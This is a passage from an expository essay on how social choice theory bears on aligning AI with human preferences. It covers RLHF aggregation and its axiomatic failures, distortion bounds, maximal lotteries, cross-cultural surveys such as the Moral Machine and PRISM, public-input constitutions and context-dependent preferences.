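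The guarantee assumes that annotators' rewards change smoothly from one point to a nearby one, and that there are enough comparisons of every pair. Whether rewards change smoothly depends on how the developer measures similarity. Two dosing schedules that differ in one digit may be very close by most measures, but a patient should not treat them as interchangeable. Having enough comparisons of every pair is unrealistic when each answer appears in only one comparison, so Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar answers first. The Paris study also shows only that clones can change the result, not how often they do so in real training data.

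### When everyone agrees and the reward disagrees

If each output's reward can be set independently, fitting respects unanimity. When everyone prefers x to y, anyone who prefers y to some third output also prefers x to it, so x has the higher Borda score. But a real reward model has to score outputs that weren't in its training data, so it computes scores from features that outputs share, and changing the score of one output changes the scores of others.

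The simplest such model is linear, meaning that an output's reward is a weighted sum of a fixed list of features. Ge, Halpern and colleagues proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) that fitting a linear reward can reverse a unanimous preference. The result covers the Bradley–Terry loss and a wide family of others, and holds even if the annotators' own preferences are linear in the same features.

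In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) explain the failure with one annotator and three answers. To put numbers on their example, suppose the annotator gives courtesy a weight of 1 and detail 0.5. The squares of the fitted weights must add up to 1.

| Answer | Detail | Courtesy | Annotator's score | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
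| Second | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Third | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |

The annotator prefers the third answer to the second, but the fitted reward ranks the second higher. The first answer differs greatly from the other two, mostly in detail, so a heavy weight on detail lowers the loss on two of the three comparisons. The second and third answers are so similar that ranking them in the wrong order adds little to the loss. The loss is lowest with a weight of about 0.998 on detail and 0.06 on courtesy.

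A developer could fit one annotator perfectly by dropping the limit on length. With several annotators, disagreement imposes a similar limit, because training penalizes a large gap between two answers' rewards whenever some annotators prefer the lower-reward answer. Ge and colleagues give an example in which this effect reverses a unanimous preference with just two unequally weighted annotators and six answers.

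More flexible rewards don't remove the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can fail for polynomials of any fixed degree, even with only three voters. They also prove that it can fail for small neural networks with one hidden layer and bounded parameters. In the polynomial proof, the number of answers grows with the degree. A polynomial of high enough degree could fit any given list of answers, but a language model can always produce more.

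It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Micha (2025), who co-wrote the original result, concludes that prevailing RLHF practice is "flawed from an axiomatic viewpoint". Hollender and Kraiczy point out that a large group of annotators will seldom agree unanimously. They think the failure matters more when the voters are a few written principles, as in constitutional AI. An answer could then get a higher reward than one that is more helpful and less toxic.

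Ge and colleagues propose a rule that avoids the failure, called *leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality*. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes it, the rule counts how many majority contests each answer wins, then fills the ranking from the top. Each place goes to the highest-scoring remaining answer that keeps the ranking so far achievable with some set of feature weights, and no answer may rank above one that everybody prefers to it. The rule also follows the majority on every pair whenever a linear reward can do so. However, it requires data on how the annotators compare every pair, and the number of optimisation problems it must solve grows with the square of the number of answers. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that accepts incomplete preferences and has fewer violations than a linear Bradley–Terry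 reward, but making it efficient for long lists of answers is still an open problem.

Hollender and Kraiczy keep the usual loss and change the data instead. They assume linear voters and a linear reward, comparisons spread evenly over every direction in the space of features, and the same distance between the two answers in every comparison. Under these and some technical assumptions, the fitted reward respects unanimity even for pairs that nobody has compared. With the Bradley–Terry loss, this is because the fitted weights point in the same direction as the average of the voters' weights, after each voter's weights are scaled to the same length. If every voter ranks one answer above another, so does their average.

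That average is a weighted sum of the kind Harsanyi derived, and it uses the same equal-length scaling as the averaging of stakeholders' priorities for donated hearts. Majorities can still lose because the reward is an average. If 51% of voters care only about detail and 49% only about courtesy, the fitted reward gives the two features nearly equal weight, while majority voting would depend only on detail. Developers would struggle to meet the assumptions exactly, since they can't easily get a language model to write answers that differ by equal amounts in every direction, but they could select or reweight comparisons to come closer.

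### What votes reveal about welfare

Comparisons don't reveal which output has the highest average utility, even with only two outputs and unlimited data. Procaccia and colleagues prove that with just two annotators, every method can be wrong about the average reward by an arbitrarily large amount.

Votes distort utilities by compressing the differences between them. Suppose each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a person votes for output y over output z with probability σ(η × (u(y) − u(z))), where η measures how closely votes follow utilities. At η = 0, everyone votes at random. At η = 10, a person picks the output with higher utility 73% of the time if the gap is 0.1, and more than 99% of the time if it is 0.5.

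With η still at 10, a user whose utilities for two answers differ by 0.01 has a chance of voting for the preferred one that is 2.5 percentage points above even. For a user with a gap of 1, it is 50 points above even. The second user has 100 times as much at stake but only 20 times as much influence. Now suppose about 4.8% of users give one special answer a utility of 1 and every other answer 0, while everyone else gives the special answer 0 and every other answer 0.01. Votes on each pair of answers split evenly. The special answer has an average utility of 0.048, five times that of any other, but it can't be identified from the separate votes.

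Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, use this construction to measure how much welfare a rule can lose. A rule's *distortion* is the highest possible ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility the rule delivers. A distortion of 5 means that in the worst case, users get a fifth of what they could have had. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user supplies one comparison, every rule has a distortion of at least

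(η/2) × (1 + exp(−η))/(1 − exp(−η)),

provided there are enough options. This is about η/2 when η is large. If users supply two or more comparisons each, the proof covers only rules that meet a further condition: an option that loses to every other by majority may get no more than an equal share of the probability. Borda meets it.

Borda's distortion is at least about η for large η, and Gölz and colleagues showed only that it grows no faster than η². Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, closed most of that gap by proving that the distortion of both Borda and Copeland is at most twice the formula above. At η = 10, Borda therefore achieves at least about a tenth of the best average utility. The lottery that follows one randomly chosen person does worse because its distortion grows with the number of options.

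These guarantees get weaker as votes become more accurate. If people never make mistakes, Borda's distortion has no upper limit. Noise helps because people with strong preferences vote more consistently than people with weak ones, so with enough data the size of a majority reflects how strongly people prefer an option as well as how many prefer it.

Public rankings of AI models have the same weakness. Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models, fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes. By the same bounds, its top-ranked model could be about η times less useful to the average user than another model on the list. These are worst cases, and the proofs give no evidence that the populations that produce them are common.

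### Choosing by lottery

A *maximal lottery* does better than Borda on this measure. It assigns each output a probability so that no single output or other lottery would beat the lottery on average in majority votes. If one output beats every other by majority, the lottery always picks it. In the example with 55 and 45 annotators, it therefore picks A, although 45 of them rank A last.

When majorities form a cycle, the maximal lottery spreads its probability across the answers in the cycle. Among the 23 voters whose ballots gave three different winners under three rules, A beats B by 1 vote, B beats C by 3 and C beats A by 7. The lottery picks A with probability 3/11, B with 7/11 and C, the Borda winner, with only 1/11. Against a rival that always answers A, the lottery loses by 1 vote when it picks B and wins by 7 when it picks C. It picks B seven times as often as C, so its average margin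 is zero.

Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of maximal lotteries exactly matches their lower bound, so no rule can guarantee lower distortion with one comparison per user. Roughly, the loss from compressed votes enters Borda's calculation twice, because Borda compares two outputs through their results against everything else, but enters a maximal lottery's only once, because the lottery must at least tie the best alternative in a direct comparison.

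*Nash learning from human feedback*, which Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed in 2024, applies the idea to language models. Developers train a model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, without giving either a score. They then treat training as a game between two language models, in which the model whose answer people prefer wins. They aim for an equilibrium, where neither model can do better by changing its answers. Since nobody can list every possible answer, developers approach the equilibrium by having the model compete against versions of itself.

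Developers also limit how far training may move a model from its starting version, which affects the two methods differently. Suppose most comparisons in the data involve an answer C that the starting model almost never gives. The limit keeps C rare, so training is effectively choosing between two other answers, A and B. RLHF still bases their rewards mainly on how each did against C. If a tiny minority loves B, B can do slightly better than A against C, even though A is far better on average. Gölz and colleagues show that RLHF's distortion can then grow exponentially with η, whereas Nash learning keeps its guarantee.

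*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) traces this exponential loss to the mismatch between the answers people compared and the answers the starting model gives. If the two match, a version of RLHF that caps extreme rewards has a distortion proportional to η, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. This result weakens the case for replacing RLHF and suggests that developers should collect comparisons of answers the model gives.

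Maximal lotteries also have drawbacks. *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) gives an example in which two of three voters prefer one option to another, so the second has no chance. Adding a third option that creates a cycle raises the second option's chance to one in three. Adding a near-copy of an existing option can also affect the lottery, however close the copy is, though adding an exact copy doesn't. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) adds that small changes in the population can shift the probabilities even if no majority preference reverses. Suppose one of the 23 voters, who ranks C first, B second and A last, swaps A and B. A's lead over B grows from 1 vote to 3, and C's chance rises from 9% to 23%, although nobody has changed their mind about C.

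### Asking annotators for more

The lower bound on distortion applies when each person makes only one comparison, so developers could ask each person for more. For example, half the people in one group might always want a detailed answer and the other half a short one, while everyone in a second group is indifferent and picks at random. If each annotator judges one pair, both groups split evenly. If each annotator judges two pairs, their two choices always match in the first group but only half the time in the second.

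The difference matters to developers who want to avoid polarising answers. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the public and 1 to the other half. The totals are equal, but Nash welfare, which multiplies utilities, is higher for the first. With one comparison per annotator, developers cannot tell which answer is which. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per annotator can reveal how common each type of preference is, and developers could then maximise whatever welfare function they chose. The results assume that each annotator's preferences are linear in known features and that the population meets some further conditions. Developers also have to record which judgments came from the same person, because anonymous pooling discards that information.

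Another proposal is to have annotators pick the best of three answers. In a model where utilities follow certain patterns across the population, these choices, unlike choices between two answers, reveal almost everything about how utilities are distributed. Researchers have also suggested recording how long annotators take, on the assumption that people decide faster when they care more.

Developers who use the Bradley–Terry formula to recover the strength of preferences also assume that everyone's votes are equally noisy. Suppose Ruth and Tomas care equally about which of two answers they get, but Ruth rushes and picks her favourite 73% of the time, while Tomas is careful and picks his 95% of the time. The formula gives Ruth a gap of one point between the two answers and Tomas a gap of three, so a sum of their rewards counts Tomas three times as heavily. The distortion bounds likewise use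 the same η for everyone and put all utilities between 0 and 1.

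## How much do cultures disagree, and what happens when their answers are pooled?

The theorems allow for any pattern of preferences, so a developer can't use them to learn how much people actually disagree. In surveys across many countries, people often lean the same way on a moral question but differ over how much it matters, and opinions vary widely inside each country. When researchers pool the answers, the result depends on the aggregation rule, whom they asked, and what they let people say.

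### Forty million decisions about driverless cars

The best-known evidence comes from *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), which used an online game to collect almost 40 million decisions from over 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. Players saw a driverless car whose brakes had failed and chose which of two groups it should kill. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the number, age, sex, fitness and social status of the characters, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally.

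The researchers worked out how much each attribute changed a character's chance of being spared. Being young instead of old raised it by 49 percentage points. The three strongest preferences were for sparing the young over the old, humans over animals, and more lives over fewer. Nearly half a million players also answered questions about their age, education, sex, income, politics and religion, and none of these characteristics reversed any preference.

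The researchers then took the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and grouped them by how similar their nine preferences were. They found a Western cluster (North America and much of Europe), an Eastern cluster (including Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia) and a Southern cluster (mostly Latin America, with France and some territories it once governed). The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Respondents in the Southern cluster also cared more about sparing women and fit people, and less about sparing humans over pets.

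These clusters differ mainly in how much weight they give to preferences they share, but different weights can still lead to opposite decisions. Suppose two countries both want a car to spare the young and to spare more people. The first counts one child as equal to three elderly people, and the second counts one child as equal to one and a half. Both would save one child over one elderly person, and four elderly people over one child. But between one child and two elderly people, the first country would save the child and the second would save the two elderly people.

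Circumstances may explain some of the other differences. Players from poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally, presumably because they see more rule-breaking and less punishment for it. Two people might both believe that pedestrians should bear the risks they choose to take, but still disagree about a particular pedestrian because one of them lives in a city with hardly any safe crossings.

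A widely shared preference can also conflict with a principle that a government wants to uphold. In 2017 a German ethics commission on automated driving said that cars must not distinguish between people by personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues don't think policymakers have to follow the players' preference, but they warn of a strong backlash if a car sacrifices children.

The three clusters are weaker evidence of moral blocs than they may seem. Before grouping the countries, the researchers rescaled each preference to have the same spread, so differences over a weak preference counted as much as differences over a strong one. The clusters do broadly match an existing map of world cultures, and the further a country is culturally from the United States, the more its answers tended to differ from American ones (a correlation of 0.49). But the players chose to take part, and Awad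 and colleagues describe them as close to the internet-connected, tech-savvy people who might be the first to buy driverless cars.

### The same word for different principles

Chatbots give people many more things to disagree about. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking online workers born in 75 countries. The participants described what they wanted from an AI system, then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the replies. The sample included groups matched to the British and American censuses, but the full sample was disproportionately white, Western and educated.

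Participants rated the importance of several qualities in a model on a scale from 0 to 100. Factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89, and most people gave them high scores. Alignment with values averaged only 54, and answers were spread over most of the scale. So participants disagreed about whether a model's values should matter much, which is a separate question from which values it should have.

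They also agree less about accuracy than they seem to. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) examined short statements in which the same 1,500 people described how an AI system should behave. Truthfulness was by far the most common request, at 49%, but people meant different things by it. Some wanted claims with sources, others wanted expert opinion, and others wanted to hear unpopular views. A reply that only reports what most nutritionists think about a diet might satisfy the second group and annoy the third.

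Unlike the two countries in the driving example, which weighted shared principles differently, people here use the same word for different principles. If they voted on a rule such as "be truthful", it would pass easily, but the developer would still not know how the assistant should answer. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe a similar finding from the Global AI Dialogues, a study of public attitudes in several countries. Participants agreed that AI in education should be accessible, but Nigerians took this to mean high-quality output, while Japanese and German participants took it to mean personalisation.

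Participants openly disagreed about how human a model should seem and how strict its safeguards should be. The percentages are approximate, because the statements averaged only 40 words and someone who didn't mention a value may still hold it. The two people who classified the statements also agreed only moderately, scoring 0.49 on a measure where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

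None of this shows how much of the disagreement lies between countries and how much lies within them. Researchers at Meta addressed that question with much better samples in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025). They surveyed 15,000 people, chosen to be nationally representative of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants picked their favourite of four replies to everyday chatbot prompts. Two replies leaned towards opposite ends of a scale of values, one was balanced, and one was a language model's default answer. One scale ran from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and another from economic and physical security to individual autonomy.

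In all five countries, scores centred on the balanced middle, but a substantial share of people fell clearly into each of the four combinations of values. Some of that spread must be chance. Each person saw 20 of the 60 prompts, about 14 of which concerned these two scales, so each score rests on roughly seven choices. Someone choosing at random among the balanced reply and the two that leaned either way would score below 0.35 or above 0.65, on a scale from 0 to 1, about a third of the time. Even so, a country's average is a poor guide to what any one of its citizens wants. That weakens Mishra's case for building models for narrower groups, at least if the groups are countries.

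### What designers decide before anyone votes

The theorems of social choice start from a list of voters and their preferences, which someone has to produce first. In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2020) separates three choices that designers make when they want an AI system to follow society's views: whose views count (*standing*), how to find out what those views are (*measurement*), and how to combine them (*aggregation*).

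Designers can't leave these choices to the AI system or to a vote, because somebody has to set up the vote. Baum's example is that women in the United States first gained the right to vote because men voted to give it to them.

Standing, meaning whose preferences count, matters whenever a decision affects people who have no say in it. A driverless car that learns from its passengers may drive fast to suit them, while everyone else bears the pollution. One study found that a car's energy use per mile can vary by 13% depending on how it is programmed to drive. The problem is harder for children, future generations and animals. About a quarter of humanity is under 15, and no survey can include people who haven't been born.

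People's views are hard to measure because they depend on how researchers ask. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount future gains and losses. The estimated rates ran from −6%, meaning people valued the future more than the present, to infinity, meaning they gave the future no value. Baum also describes an environmentalist who drives fast but thinks people should drive slowly. Whether a self-driving car speeds for her would depend on whether it learned her preferences from her driving or from a questionnaire.

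The Moral Machine data show how much standing can matter. The number of respondents per country ranged from 101 to 448,125. The largest country supplies close to a fifth of the votes if every player counts equally, but only one vote in 130 if every country in the cluster analysis counts equally. Suppose 70% of players in that country would save one child over two elderly people, but only 46% of players elsewhere would. A majority vote would then save the child (51%) if players count equally, but the elderly pair (54%) if countries do.

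The game also made players choose which group would die in every dilemma and gave them no way to say that age should make no difference. The 49-point advantage for the young would be the same if 49% of players always spared the young and the other 51% ignored age. A car that followed the pooled choices would then favour the young, even though a direct vote on whether cars may consider age would ban it by 51 to 49. Other patterns of opinion would produce the same figure, so the figure alone can't show whether players were split this way.

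Chatbot developers face a similar problem, because a language model usually writes the answers that people compare. Suppose a user says they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If all four candidate replies are secular, a religious annotator can only choose a favourite among them, and no voting rule can select a religious reply.

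Zhang and colleagues found that this happens often. When they drew sets of four replies from a model in the usual way, only 15% of the sets included a reply that reflected traditional values, and 30% included one that reflected concern for security. Asking a model to write four replies "that represent diverse values" raised these figures to 60% and 53%. Standard training methods learned preferences for traditional values or security poorly from the usual replies, even when those came from 21 different models, and much better from the varied ones.

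The models' own leanings explain the gap. In English, all 21 models gave mostly secular answers that favoured self-expression, and these matched only 41% of participants' scores. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) found the same tendency in advice on dilemmas such as arranged marriage and duty to parents. Three newer AI systems gave users from ten countries advice that was, on average, 0.76 points more individualist on a five-point scale than survey answers in those countries would predict. Japan was the exception, since the systems treated Japanese users as more group-minded than they are.

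Baum thinks all this weakens the case for building AI systems on society's views, because one attraction of that approach was that designers wouldn't have to impose their own. That seems right, but Baum acknowledges that a designer who writes the ethics directly also has to decide whose interests count. Asking the public at least produces evidence that others can check.

### Averaging the players

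Researchers have already turned the Moral Machine data into a working decision system. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used about 18 million choices from 1.3 million players. The method works as follows:

1. For each player, fit a list of weights on 23 features, such as the number of people at risk and whether they are crossing legally.
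2. Average everyone's weights into one list.
3. When a car faces a dilemma, score each option with the average weights and choose the highest.

The researchers had planned to finish with a vote, but they proved that Borda, Copeland and the other common voting rules would all choose the option with the highest score, so the choice of rule no longer matters by then. In the earlier example, 23 ballots produced three different winners under three rules. The agreement here doesn't solve that problem, because the averaging in the second step has already replaced 1.3 million conflicting people with one imaginary person whose judgments vary randomly around the average.

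The system chose the same option as a Borda vote among the individual models 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% of the time with ten. Averaging is therefore a good shortcut if the individual models are accurate. The researchers couldn't test the models' accuracy, because nobody knows what all 1.3 million players would have chosen in a new dilemma.

Noothigattu and colleagues' models of individual players may be inaccurate, because each player supplied only about 14 choices. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* reports a later test of similar models on 200 Moral Machine players who had made about 69 choices each. The models correctly predicted 60% of the held-back choices, compared with 50% for guessing. Noothigattu and colleagues expect most individual errors to cancel out in the average. Averaging cancels random errors, but not errors that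 many players share, such as those from clicking through the game without thinking.

Averaging also treats minorities worse than their numbers would suggest. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) study how often a minority gets its way when it disagrees with the majority, using a simple population in which everyone in a group has the same weights.

Suppose 70% of people care only about saving more lives, and 30% care only about sparing those who cross legally. Averaging their weights gives 0.7 for lives and 0.3 for legality. If dilemmas vary evenly in both features, the minority gets its way in about 26% of the dilemmas where the groups disagree, slightly less than its 30% share of the population. That figure shrinks as the disagreement grows, falling to about 13% if the groups' priorities are closer to opposite (an angle of 150 degrees between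 their lists of weights instead of 90).

Strategic answers make this worse. If the majority expects the minority to report its weights honestly, it can pretend to *dislike* sparing people who cross legally. Each group's weights must have the same overall length, so the majority reports about 0.90 for lives and −0.43 for legality:

| | Lives | Legality |
|---|---|---|
| Majority's report × 0.7 | 0.63 | −0.30 |
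| Minority's report × 0.3 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Sum | 0.63 | 0 |

The result is exactly what the majority wants, and the minority can't get a result it likes better by reporting anything else. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute whenever the two groups reach a stable outcome of this kind. If the groups are nearly equal in size and almost directly opposed, no stable outcome exists.

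People playing an online game had little reason to calculate like this, because their answers would not control any real car. Taking the median of each weight instead of the average removes the incentive to lie, but in this model the majority then wins every dispute, even when everyone is honest. Following a randomly chosen person also removes the incentive, and lets the minority win exactly 30% of the disputes.

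### Who gains and who loses

Using a lottery has a downside, which *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* measures on real choices. The paper compares several rules using data on kidney allocation, food charity, trolley problems from the Moral Machine, and the language-model answers that Meta collected. For each rule, it calculates how much each person would gain or lose compared with a system that chose between every pair of options at random.

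To illustrate the rules, suppose nine users each prefer answer A to answer B by 1 unit of utility, and a tenth prefers B to A by 5 units.

| Rule | Chance of A | Each of the nine | The tenth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 100% | +0.5 | −2.5 | 2.0 |
| Follow a random person | 90% | +0.4 | −2.0 | 1.6 |
| Nobody loses more than 1 | 70% | +0.2 | −1.0 | 0.8 |
| Nobody loses anything | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

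Protecting the tenth person completely takes away everything the other nine had gained. When there are many questions, the system could instead decide some of them in the tenth person's favor, but protecting one person with unusual and strong preferences can still mean large losses for the others.

The researchers saw this pattern among 2,387 people who had compared language-model answers. Some of them ended up worse off than they would have been with random choices, whether the system maximised the total, followed a random person or used standard RLHF. Limits on individual losses prevented this, but tighter limits reduced the average person's gain. Most of that reduction came from protecting a small number of people.

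Standard RLHF can resemble the lottery. Suppose a trained model gives each answer as often as its reward model predicts that annotators would prefer it, and users ask the same mix of questions that annotators judged. Then everyone's expected welfare is the same as if the model followed a randomly drawn annotator on each question. This is compatible with the Borda result, which concerns only the order of the rewards. The resemblance ends if training pushes the model further towards the highest-scoring answer.

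The cost of following a random person differed between the four sets of data:

| Choices about | Total welfare lost by the lottery | Held-back choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Kidneys | 15.7% | 87.8% |
| Language-model answers | 26.0% | 74.5% |
| Food charity | 31.0% | 79.5% |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 60.1% |

The lottery lost more where majorities were narrower. People mostly agreed about which features should count in a patient's favour and disagreed about how much. In trolley problems, they often also disagreed about whether a feature should count for or against someone. But the models of individuals were least accurate for trolley problems, where the loss was largest. Errors in those models look like disagreement, so the real loss may be smaller than 41.8%.

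All four comparisons have other limits. The food-charity data come from only 19 people, though they were donors, volunteers, staff and recipient organisations with a stake in the result. The researchers used the Bradley–Terry formula to estimate the strength of preferences, so careful participants can count for more. They also tried to estimate how much each person's participation helped or harmed every other person. Estimates from two halves of the same data hardly agreed for trolley problems (a correlation of 0.08) but were much more consistent for kidneys (0.90).

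### Public input at two companies

Anthropic's experiment in collective constitutional AI avoided most of these trade-offs by keeping only what people agreed on. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The organisers then wrote a constitution from statements that had support across the opinion groups that the voting revealed. A model trained on it showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own constitution and performed about as well on tests of language and mathematics.

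This method protects minorities because a proposal that one group strongly opposes is unlikely to enter the constitution. For the same reason, it leaves out the questions the public most needs to settle. When a constitution has no rule about a contested subject, the model's behavior depends on its other principles and its earlier training, which the public didn't vote on. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also point out that this was the only step towards a participatory constitution they could find, and that it included only people in the United States.

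In a broader exercise in 2025, OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people in several countries and compared their rankings of model answers with what its Model Spec would recommend. It reported that the two mostly agreed. It changed the Model Spec in response to some of the disagreements and declined to do so for others. Under Coyne's distinction among annotators' roles, the participants supplied evidence and OpenAI kept the authority. High average agreement can also hide a minority that consistently disagrees about the same few subjects.

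### Which rule do people think is fair?

The public could also choose the aggregation rule. Experiments suggest that people want more protection for the worst-off than a simple sum provides, but how much they want depends on the question.

In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to Align AI Systems with Principles of Justice* (2023), Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran five studies with about 2,500 participants. In one game, players gathered wood from fields with many trees or few. An AI assistant could either concentrate on the richest fields, which raised the group's total, or help the players with the poorest fields. Participants who didn't know their field in advance chose to help the worst-off more often than those who did.

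The researchers found that attitudes to risk didn't adequately explain why participants helped the worst-off, so caution about their own prospects, like that of Vickrey's observer, seems not to be the whole reason. Participants behind the veil more often mentioned fairness without being prompted, and were more likely to stand by their choice after learning their position. This is some evidence that people treat accidents of birth differently from ordinary gambles.

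Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, compared the sum of utilities with the product (Nash welfare). They asked online participants, 102 in each of four versions of the study, to pick the "best compromise" among three health proposals. One scenario described how many dollars each proposal would take off the cost of a medical visit for three groups of equal size:

| Proposal | First group | Second group | Third group | Sum | Product | Lowest |
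|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51 | 1 | 1 | 53 | 51 | 1 |
| Two | 1 | 101 | 101 | **203** | 10,201 | 1 |
| Three | 51 | 51 | 51 | 153 | **132,651** | **51** |

When one proposal had the highest sum and another had the highest product, participants strongly preferred the one with the highest product. Language models' answers to the same questions differed from people's in important ways, so a developer looking for a compromise shouldn't assume that a model can stand in for the public.

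People's preference for the product doesn't mean that they want maximin, even though both rules pick the third proposal here. Moore and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which participants preferred the highest total to the best result for the worst-off. Together with the veil-of-ignorance studies, this suggests that many people want to give the worse off some but not absolute priority. However, no experiment compared every rule in the same setting, and asking for the "best compromise" may encourage people to look for an equal division.

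The choice between the sum and the product may also matter less often than the theory suggests. When Moore and colleagues generated scenarios with random numbers, the two gave different results about 17% of the time.

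## What if what people value depends on the context?

The aggregation rules in the earlier sections start from one ranking per person. But people often rank the same options differently in different settings, and this can happen in at least four ways. The other options on offer can change what a person chooses. People may have no preference until someone asks for one, and then form it partly in response to the question. They may value different goods that they can't compare on a common scale. And a judgment that one answer is better may hold only for a particular role or task.

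If people's preferences change with the available options or the task, that mostly makes them harder to record. The problem is more serious if people form preferences only when asked, or have no common scale for valuing different goods, because a person may then have no single ranking for a developer to record.

### The last apple

In a well-known example from Amartya Sen, a dinner guest politely declines the last apple in a basket, but would have taken one if there had been two (retold in Bossert and Suzumura, 2008, *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*). Adding a second apple reverses her choice between an apple and nothing. Her choices fail the standard tests of consistency, although there is nothing wrong with her reasoning. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concluded that we can't tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such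 as the person's objectives, values or norms.

Menus can also carry information. In another of Sen's examples, someone accepts a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would stay at home if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine. She would never take the cocaine, but the offer would change her view of the acquaintance.

Annotators can learn from a menu in the same way. Ruth prefers a full answer about coming off an antidepressant to a refusal. If a third draft tells the user to stop taking the drug at once, she may decide that the model is unsafe about medicines and prefer the refusal.

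This matters to developers who collect judgments two at a time, as RLHF usually does. Suppose a developer asks many guests like Sen's to compare "nothing" with each of two apples, and the apples with each other. "Nothing" wins both of its comparisons, and the apples tie, so the Borda rule gives "nothing" a score of 1 and each apple 0.25. A robot waiter following these scores would bring the guests nothing even when the basket held two apples and every guest would like one. The developer can fix this by asking about the menus the robot will face and pooling the answers for each menu separately. This takes more work but doesn't require changing the aggregation rules.

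### Preferences that depend on how someone asks

In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic borrows a joke about three baseball umpires. One calls the pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says they aren't anything until he calls them. Slovic thinks preferences are often like the third umpire's calls, in that people form them only when asked to choose.

His main evidence comes from gambles, including some that he and Sarah Lichtenstein offered on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. One bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Each is worth 9 chips on average, and gamblers chose them about equally often. But when the researchers asked people the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the first bet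 put a higher price on the second.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit this finding. They listed thirteen possible flaws in the earlier experiments, including that psychologists had run them, and ran their own experiments to control for these flaws. The reversals persisted, though other researchers eventually eliminated them in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

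The same thing happens without gambling. In a 1990 study, Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman asked participants to choose between delayed payments, such as $1,600 in eighteen months and $2,500 in five years. Participants chose the earlier payment 74% of the time. But when they had to name the smallest immediate sum they would accept in exchange for each payment, they put a higher value on the later one 75% of the time. The group's ranking of the payments therefore depends on whether we pool people's choices or their prices.

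Slovic's explanation is that people who must answer in dollars pay more attention to the dollar amounts. When the researchers replaced cash prizes with things like cinema passes and restaurant dinners, reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

Collecting more data won't help a developer here, because it would only measure both majorities more precisely. It is also unclear which majority to trust. Slovic warns against assuming that choices show people's true preferences and that only prices are biased. Whoever decides whether to ask for rankings or ratings may therefore influence which answer wins before any aggregation rule is applied.

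### The same moral question on different days

In those experiments, the researchers varied the question. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, kept it the same. They asked online participants which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 questions. Six pairs of patients came back in every session, with the patients and their features in a new order so that people would be less likely to notice. This was one of them:

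| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 25 | 20 |
| Elderly dependents | 2 | 1 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 7 |
| Weekly hours of work after the transplant | 10 | 30 |
| Weight | Normal | Overweight |

Patient A got the kidney in 63% of all answers, and participants departed from their own usual answer 14% of the time. For the three controversial pairs in this study, the rate ran from 12% to 14%. For three pairs on which nearly everyone agreed, it was 1% or less. Only 5 of the 52 participants gave the same answer every time to all six. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 10–18% for controversial pairs across this study and a smaller one with 19 participants, but the averages in its tables run from about 10% to 14%.)

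These inconsistencies don't seem to come from carelessness. People took longer when they departed from their usual answer. For one pair of patients, for example, they took 13.7 seconds on average instead of 9.1. They also changed their answers more often when their other choices implied that they gave the two patients similar priority.

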